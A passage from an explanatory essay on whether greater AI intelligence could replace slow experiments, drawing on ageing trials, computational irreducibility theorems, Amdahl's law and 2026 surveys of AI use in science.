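- All the Wisconsin monkeys were adults at the start, while the NIA study included juveniles and old animals.

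The 30% cuts therefore started from different levels. Suppose most of the benefit comes from cutting food from 100 units to 85. Monkeys cut from 100 to 70 gain all of that benefit, but monkeys cut from 85 to 60 gain little over their comparison group, which already has most of it. This fits the finding that the NIA's older males lived unusually long for captive monkeys, whether or not they were underfed.

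The joint analysis concluded that eating less improves monkeys' health, and that its effect on survival depends on diet, sex and the age at which it starts. A model fitted to the Wisconsin results alone would have wrongly predicted a benefit for the NIA monkeys. More computing wouldn't have fixed this, because the fault would have been in the data about diet. A careful planner might have prevented the confusion, because both groups knew in 1989 what they were feeding their animals. A third group of monkeys on measured portions of the Wisconsin food could have separated the effects without lengthening the study.

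### When a larger trial is a faster one

Whether a sponsor with enough money can avoid such waits by enrolling more people depends on when the treatment starts to affect deaths.

If a drug multiplies the death rate by r, a trial with two equal groups needs about

$$E = \frac{31.4}{(\ln r)^2}$$

deaths for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a drug that cuts the death rate by 20%, r is 0.8 and E is about 630. Suppose the participants are 70 years old, and 2% of them die each year without the drug and 1.6% with it. Then 10,000 people produce 180 deaths a year, and the trial takes three and a half years. With 100,000 people it takes about four months.

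Now suppose that people have to start the drug at 50 and that it has no effect on deaths until they are 70. If D is the delay, N the number of participants still in the trial at 70 and m their average yearly death rate, the trial lasts

$$T = D + \frac{E}{Nm}$$

More participants shrink only the second term.

| Participants | Effect begins at once | Effect begins after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 years | 23.5 years |
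| 100,000 | 4 months | 20.3 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks | 20.0 years |

A drug that slows ageing might fall between these cases. If it made the death rate rise 10% more slowly with age, the rate would be only 0.9% lower than normal after one year and 8% lower after ten. A trial would have to record about 420,000 deaths to detect the one-year difference and about 4,200 to detect the ten-year difference. A larger trial could in principle replace some of the waiting, but a one-year trial would need more than 20 million 70-year-olds.

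### Could ageing be predicted anyway?

People who expect ageing to become predictable can point to animals that age quickly, without waiting for deaths in a new human trial. Mice live about three years and some killifish less than one, so a laboratory can test hundreds of treatments until the animals die, as battery researchers test cells until they fail. Rapamycin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, lengthened the lives of mice even when they first took it at 20 months, roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person. If drugs also work in people who start them late, their effects on deaths may appear soon enough for large trials to be useful. A methylation clock that works in 185 species of mammal suggests that some of the underlying process is shared, so a model trained on many species might predict ageing in a species it wasn't trained on.

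Existing records of people also contain something like treatments. Some people are born with variants of the gene PCSK9 that keep LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, low throughout life. In one long American study, white participants with such a variant had LDL about 15% lower than others and about half the risk of coronary heart disease. Children inherit their parents' variants at random, so this comparison is closer to an experiment than most comparisons drawn from health records. The finding correctly suggested that drugs against the PCSK9 protein would prevent heart attacks.

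Damage may also be measurable in people long before it kills them, as it is in batteries long before they fail. Suppose some kind of damage grows by one unit a year, a drug slows this by 20%, and the measured change has a standard deviation of one unit across people. After six months the two groups differ by only 0.1 units, but a trial with about 1,600 people in each group would probably detect the difference. In this case a larger trial does replace waiting, because the drug starts to slow the damage at once.

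This is a good reason to expect much faster research on ageing, but a less convincing reason to think nobody will need long follow-up. Mice die mostly of cancer and people more often of heart disease, so a drug could lengthen one species' life and do little for the other. The PCSK9 evidence predicted the direction of the drugs' effect much better than its size. In a large trial, one such drug cut LDL by 59%, but major heart problems fell by only 15% over about two years. The patients already had diseased arteries, and their LDL was low only during the trial instead of for a lifetime. A good model could allow for those differences, but it would need data on how the benefit grows with time.

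The link between damage and death is the weakest part of the model. A six-month trial can show that a drug slows one kind of damage, but not that it prevents deaths. Torcetrapib improved the cholesterol measurement it targeted, yet increased deaths. Researchers could test the link on older treatments, as with models of healing after an aneurysm operation. Some old trials of blood-pressure and cholesterol drugs kept blood samples and followed their patients for decades, so researchers could check whether damage measured in first-year samples predicts who died. None of those trials tested a drug designed to slow ageing throughout the body, so the model's predictions for the first such drug would still go beyond the evidence.

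## What greater intelligence could change

A far more intelligent system might find shortcuts for predicting slow processes that people have missed. For some processes, though, computer scientists have proved that no shortcut exists.

### Processes without shortcuts

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that many natural processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can compute the outcome in fewer steps than the process itself takes. His examples are rows of black and white cells that change colour by a fixed rule. Under rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black a step earlier. This rule does have a shortcut. If the row starts with a single black cell, the cell 2k − t places to its right is black after t steps whenever

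$$\binom{t}{k} = \frac{t!}{k!\,(t-k)!}$$

is odd. With both numbers written in binary, that happens when t has a 1 in every place where k has one. About 30 comparisons therefore give the colour of any cell after a billion steps.

A process can be irreducible, meaning that its outcome can't be predicted without working through every step, and still run far faster on a computer than in the world. Wolfram found no shortcut for Rule 30, a simple cellular automaton. Its pattern widens as it grows, so following it for n steps takes about n² cell updates, or a trillion for a million steps. An ordinary computer can do that within an hour. A natural process that took one such step a day would need 2,700 years to complete a million steps.

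Whether simulation can replace waiting depends on how much time each step of the simulation can cover. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in 40 six-hour steps and finishes in under a minute. A simulation of atoms, by contrast, has to recompute the forces every few femtoseconds, so no computer can run it as fast as the real process.

Wolfram's claim about rule 30 was a conjecture, but Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns had proved a related theorem in 1965. Suppose a predictor could work out what any program will print within T steps, using only T/2 steps on the same computer. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and prints the opposite of the prediction. The program would finish before step T, and the prediction would be wrong. So no predictor can halve the time for every program, though one might do so for nearly every program that anyone cares about.

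In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure of how much computing went into a finished object. The logical depth of a string of symbols x is

$$D_s(x) = \min\{\,T(p) : p \text{ prints } x,\ |p| \le K(x)+s\,\}$$

where T(p) is the running time of a program p, |p| is its length, K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and s is a small allowance. The limit on length excludes programs that simply contain the answer. A million coin tosses are shallow, because hardly any program is shorter than the list of results, and printing a list is quick. A million colours of rule 30's middle cell are probably deep, because a tiny program produces them but has to run for a long time.

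Anyone who already has a deep string can skip the long computation that produces it. Bennett thought a message is valuable because it saves the receiver from repeating the sender's work. AlphaFold benefited in the same way, because nobody had to rerun evolution to get the protein sequences it uses.

In 2007, Dominic Berry and colleagues proved that no general method can simulate quantum systems with work that grows more slowly than the simulated time, a result known as the no-fast-forwarding theorem. They imagined a particle that hops along two parallel tracks past N hidden bits and switches tracks at every 1. The track it ends on shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even, and the trip takes time proportional to N. Even a quantum computer has to look up at least N/2 of the bits to find this out. If a general method's work grew more slowly than the simulated time, it would need fewer lookups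 than that for large enough N, which is impossible.

Some systems are exceptions to the theorem. A formula gives an ideal pendulum's position at any time, so nobody has to simulate each swing. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov (2017) described quantum systems with similar shortcuts, such as groups of particles that don't interact with each other. They also showed that if every physically realistic system had a shortcut, quantum computers could solve far harder problems than almost anyone thinks possible.

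Berry's proof relies on an unusually awkward question, whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is odd. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so someone who misses a single bit can only guess. The share of 1s is much easier to find, since a random sample of 1,000 bits gives it to within about three percentage points, even if there are a trillion bits. A doctor who wants a drug's average effect is asking for something more like the share. Nobody has proved that predicting a liver's behavior resembles either question, so the theorems don't settle the dispute with Kelly.

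### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

When people call a computation infeasible, they usually mean that every known method is too slow, not that someone has proved a faster one impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson allows for a faster method in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, where he writes that some quantum experiments now clearly exceed what any existing ordinary computer can easily simulate, "absent a breakthrough in classical algorithms".

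Such breakthroughs do happen. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some combination of yes-or-no choices satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "A, or not B, or C". With n choices, there are $2^n$ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed c above zero. Many proofs that other problems are hard relied on it. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Lance Fortnow listed a stronger version among several assumptions that he thought nobody was likely to disprove soon.

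AI refuted both versions in October 2026. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of one refutation on 16 October, with no human input and 14 million tokens (pieces of text) of output. OpenAI announced its own on 26 October. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a much smaller factor, it is

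$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute the hypothesis but makes no practical difference. If the constant hidden by the big-O notation were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, a problem with a million choices would still take $2^{0.97n}$ steps, and one with $10^{30}$ choices would take $2^{0.66n}$. Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ choices and conditions. The observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

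The best known method is therefore weak evidence of a limit, since an assumption that experts relied on for 27 years turned out to be false. Expert guesses still have some value, because another assumption on Fortnow's 2016 list, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true. An OpenAI model proved it, along with hundreds of other results that the company released in early October. According to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), the AI solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

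The refutation also leaves open P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer it can quickly check. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he still believes the answer is no and doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime. He adds that even if the answer is yes, the algorithm might be too slow to use, and that if it is no, programs could still work well on the cases people care about. One reader replied that such confidence is hard to justify because AI may soon do hundreds of years of mathematics in months.

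Even a fast algorithm for every such problem wouldn't supply a missing measurement. It might quickly find reaction rates that fit all the data on a cell, but if many sets of rates fit, it couldn't identify the true one.

For simulation, smaller practical gains may matter more than the famous theorems. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to do a particle physics calculation that seemed to require too much computing. Anthropic's model completed it within about a month. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that AI took under four weeks to make more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules run about four times faster on average. That saves a lot of computing, but if a ten-minute prediction is followed by a week-long laboratory test, the chemist gets the result only seven and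 a half minutes sooner. Anthropic is also paying for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs.

### Mercury, starlight and old data

In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which a fast thinker could get by with fewer or shorter experiments:

- find the answer in observations that already exist;
- find a faster test that is about as reliable;
- run many quick, less reliable tests at the same time;
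- combine many tests in one experiment and untangle the results afterwards;
- build instruments, or even organisms, that carry out experiments faster;
- build something that works whichever of the likely answers is right.

Existing observations can replace a new one, and a new observation is unnecessary if a design works whatever the result would be. The other four methods still require observing the real process, but they may shorten the wait.

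How much old data can settle follows from Bayes' rule. If A and B are rival explanations and D is the data, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

When both explanations predict the data equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, so even a better reasoner couldn't use those data to choose between A and B. It could still gain a lot by thinking of explanations that others missed, working out more exactly what each one predicts, and judging better which was plausible to begin with.

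Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example, general relativity, is one where old data did favour one explanation. By the 1880s astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory allows. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Einstein's theory gives an extra shift per orbit of

$$\frac{6\pi GM}{a(1-e^2)c^2}$$

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit and e a measure of how stretched it is. For Mercury this is $5.0\times10^{-7}$ radians, and 415 orbits a century make 43 arcseconds. Einstein had nothing to adjust. The astronomer Asaph Hall had also matched Mercury, in 1894, by changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to 2.00000016, but he had picked that number because it fitted.

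Yudkowsky and Soares write that general relativity took eight years to be tested on new data, at the eclipse of May 1919. Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, so the wait was three and a half years. He had made an earlier prediction in 1911, eight years before the eclipse, but it came from an unfinished theory and gave only about half the correct bending of starlight. A German expedition set out to measure the bending at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped it.

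This history partly supports their case, because Einstein corrected his error by reasoning, not by observing an eclipse. But it also shows that one of the best reasoners in history was wrong in 1911, and anyone who had trusted his argument enough to skip the test would have used the wrong value for how much the Sun bends starlight.

Predicting a biological system's behavior requires facts about its starting state, which the laws of physics don't supply. Some optimists overlook this when they say that experiments only save computing because the known laws fit on a postcard. Nobody could deduce from those laws that fialuridine enters human mitochondria through a transporter that rodent mitochondria lack, since that difference is an accident of evolution. In 2006 researchers traced it to a stretch of four amino acids. With both species' sequences and enough insight, someone might have suspected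 the difference without a new animal experiment, but nobody had sequenced the transporter by 1993, when patients taking the drug died.

### Getting new data sooner

A faster test needs a record of agreeing with the slow one. The early voltage signal in batteries had such a record, and HDL cholesterol seemed to have one until the torcetrapib trial. Greater intelligence would help researchers choose candidate early signs and understand when they might mislead. For a new kind of treatment, someone still has to compare the early sign with the eventual outcome at least once.

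Running many poor tests at once works well if their errors are independent. If each test is right 70% of the time, the majority of 25 tests is right 98% of the time. Tests of the same kind often share errors, however. If each has an error with variance σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n tests has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

If the correlation between tests' errors (ρ) is 0.2, even a million tests are no better than five independent ones. The drug fialuridine looked safe for the liver in five animal species but proved toxic to human livers, and studies of more rodents would have given the same wrong result.

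Combining tests can save a lot of laboratory work. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain cell. A chemist numbers the compounds in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepares ten mixtures. The first mixture contains every compound whose first digit is 1, the second contains every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. The chemist can then read off the lethal compound's number, writing 1 for each mixture that kills the cell and 0 for each that doesn't. Ten tests replace 1,000, as long as no compound blocks another's effect. But if the compound takes a week to kill the cell, the chemist still has to wait a week for the result.

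Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as an example of faster instruments, since it finished two years early and $300 million under budget after its methods and machines improved. They also imagine ordering a single bacterium that makes every drug an AI would test, or one that takes instructions by radio. The first would remove many rounds of ordering and delivery, and the second would remove the wait for people to carry out steps by hand. The genome is a favourable example, though, because the delay came entirely from reading the DNA, as it did with protein structures. Better instruments can't shorten a delay that comes from development itself, such as the time a calf takes to mature.

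Designing for several outcomes suits engineering best. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. Neil Ashby's *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (2003) gives a slightly different account, in which a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction that engineers could switch on. They let the clock run without it for about 20 days, found that the clock gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicts, and then switched the correction on. Because they had prepared for both outcomes, they didn't have to build a new satellite, but they still needed a measurement to choose between the two.

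This approach works less well in a body. Doctors can't give one patient ten candidate drugs just because one of them probably works. If each drug has an independent 5% chance of doing serious harm, a patient who takes all ten has about a 40% chance of being seriously harmed.

### Larger mental simulations

A greater mind could also consider more factors when predicting what will happen. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites the psychologist Gary Klein, according to whom people typically handle about three causes and six steps when they run a situation forward in their heads. A computer model can have thousands of variables. Sotala accepts that predicting further ahead may require exponentially more measurement and computing, but doubts that people are anywhere near the limit.

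Sotala's main evidence comes from forecasting contests on world events, such as whether Greece would leave the EU. The best participants, called superforecasters, were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. In the first year, their average error score was 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the rest. Someone who always gave the outcome that later happened a 65% probability would score about 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57% would score about 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters' score was 0.07, equivalent to 81%. Many had no special knowledge of the subjects and spent only a few hours a day forecasting, so Sotala infers that a modest increase in what a mind considers can greatly improve its predictions.

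This is reasonable evidence that people fail to predict some things that could be predicted. It applies less well to slow biology because, as Sotala himself stresses, people become good at predicting only when they get quick and clear feedback. Weather forecasters get it every day, while clinical psychologists often don't and are poor predictors. The contest questions had definite answers that usually came within a year. Someone predicting how a drug taken at 50 affects deaths at 80 would wait 30 years for one round of feedback.

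Adding variables to a model helps only if someone knows how they behave. In one of Sotala's examples, an economist used three factors to predict how Poland would change after communism, and did fairly well. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was reluctant to close failing factories. A larger mental model could have included that reluctance, but he learned how strong it was by watching what happened.

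### How much faster a project gets

The arithmetic behind Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip is called Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who made the argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a share w of a project is waiting and the rest is thinking that becomes s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

If waiting takes up one tenth of a project's original duration, thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking 1,000 times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. With unlimited thinking speed, the limit is a factor of ten. If waiting takes up half the original duration, the limit is a factor of two.

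Cutting the waiting time by a factor of q changes the limit, because w in the formula becomes w/q. The table shows the result for a project in which waiting initially takes one tenth of the time.

| Thinking speed | Waiting unchanged | Waiting halved | Waiting cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 5.3 | 7.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 times faster | 9.9 | 20 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 20 | 100 |

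Once thinking is very fast, halving the waiting roughly doubles the speed of a project, while even faster thinking barely helps. A fast thinker would therefore put most of its effort into reducing the waiting, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Amodei's forecast that biology will progress roughly ten times faster is consistent with different amounts of waiting. If thinking took almost no time, a tenth of the time projects take now could be waiting that nobody can shorten, or half could be waiting that can be cut to a fifth of its current length.

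Greater intelligence can also reduce waiting by improving the choice of what to test, even if no test gets faster. Suppose a trial takes three years, each new drug has a 10% chance of working, and a company tries one drug at a time. It will need ten trials on average, or 30 years. If better reasoning about which drug to try raises the chance to 50%, it will need an average of two trials, or six years. This may be the most realistic way for intelligence to save decades, and it requires only predictions that are right more often, not a simulation trusted to replace a trial. The total still can't fall below three years, because at least one trial is needed.

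Amdahl's law gives the time to finish one project, not the number that finish each year. If a system runs 1,000 three-year trials in parallel, each for a different disease, patients with any of those diseases have a result after three years. Running the trials one after another would take 3,000 years. Parallel trials don't save time when each trial's design depends on the results of the one before. Five such three-year trials take 15 years, however many others are running.

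### Where research waits now

Studies of how scientists use AI give some idea of which part of Amdahl's formula is changing. AI companies ran or helped run the largest of these studies.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini models, a list of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. Someone who works 45 hours a week would therefore do the same work 1.18 times as fast. Nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*). Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to physical experiments and checking results. The survey answers are the scientists' own estimates, and more than half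 didn't report a growing backlog, so the shift is far from universal.

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed about 207,000 research sessions with its Claude models. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that scientists used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing, and rarely for the types of task that include most physical work. In an economic model from Anthropic's study, current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and output could rise 15- to 16-fold if AI took over every step that isn't physical. These are scenarios, not forecasts. If the model worked like Amdahl's law, a limit of 16 would mean only about 6% of the work in those fields is physical. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

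OpenAI's study *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) provides less direct evidence for the same point. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT, and 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study doesn't measure discoveries, and Liao and colleagues note that faster work on some tasks may achieve little if other essential tasks remain slow.

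The difference between fields comes largely from how much time and money it takes to check an idea. In mathematics, a computer can check a proposed proof quickly and at almost no cost, so an AI can try huge numbers of ideas and keep the ones that work. This is how an AI could overturn a 27-year-old hypothesis with 14 million tokens of output. In biomedicine, each check is slow, expensive and only partly informative (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*).

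In a case from 2025, researchers asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days it suggested the explanation that José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. Some of the clues were in the group's earlier papers. The system might have saved them much of the time they spent looking for the idea, but they would still have needed experiments to test it.

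A growing backlog of hypotheses may reflect a shortage of laboratory capacity rather than the slowness of natural processes. A laboratory with 500 ideas to test and room for 50 tests at a time would need ten weeks if each test took a week, and a laboratory ten times as large would need one. If each test took three years, the larger laboratory would cut the total from 30 years to three, but no further spending would bring the results sooner. The surveys' backlogs probably contain both kinds of test, and more robots and laboratory space would shorten many of those backlogs.
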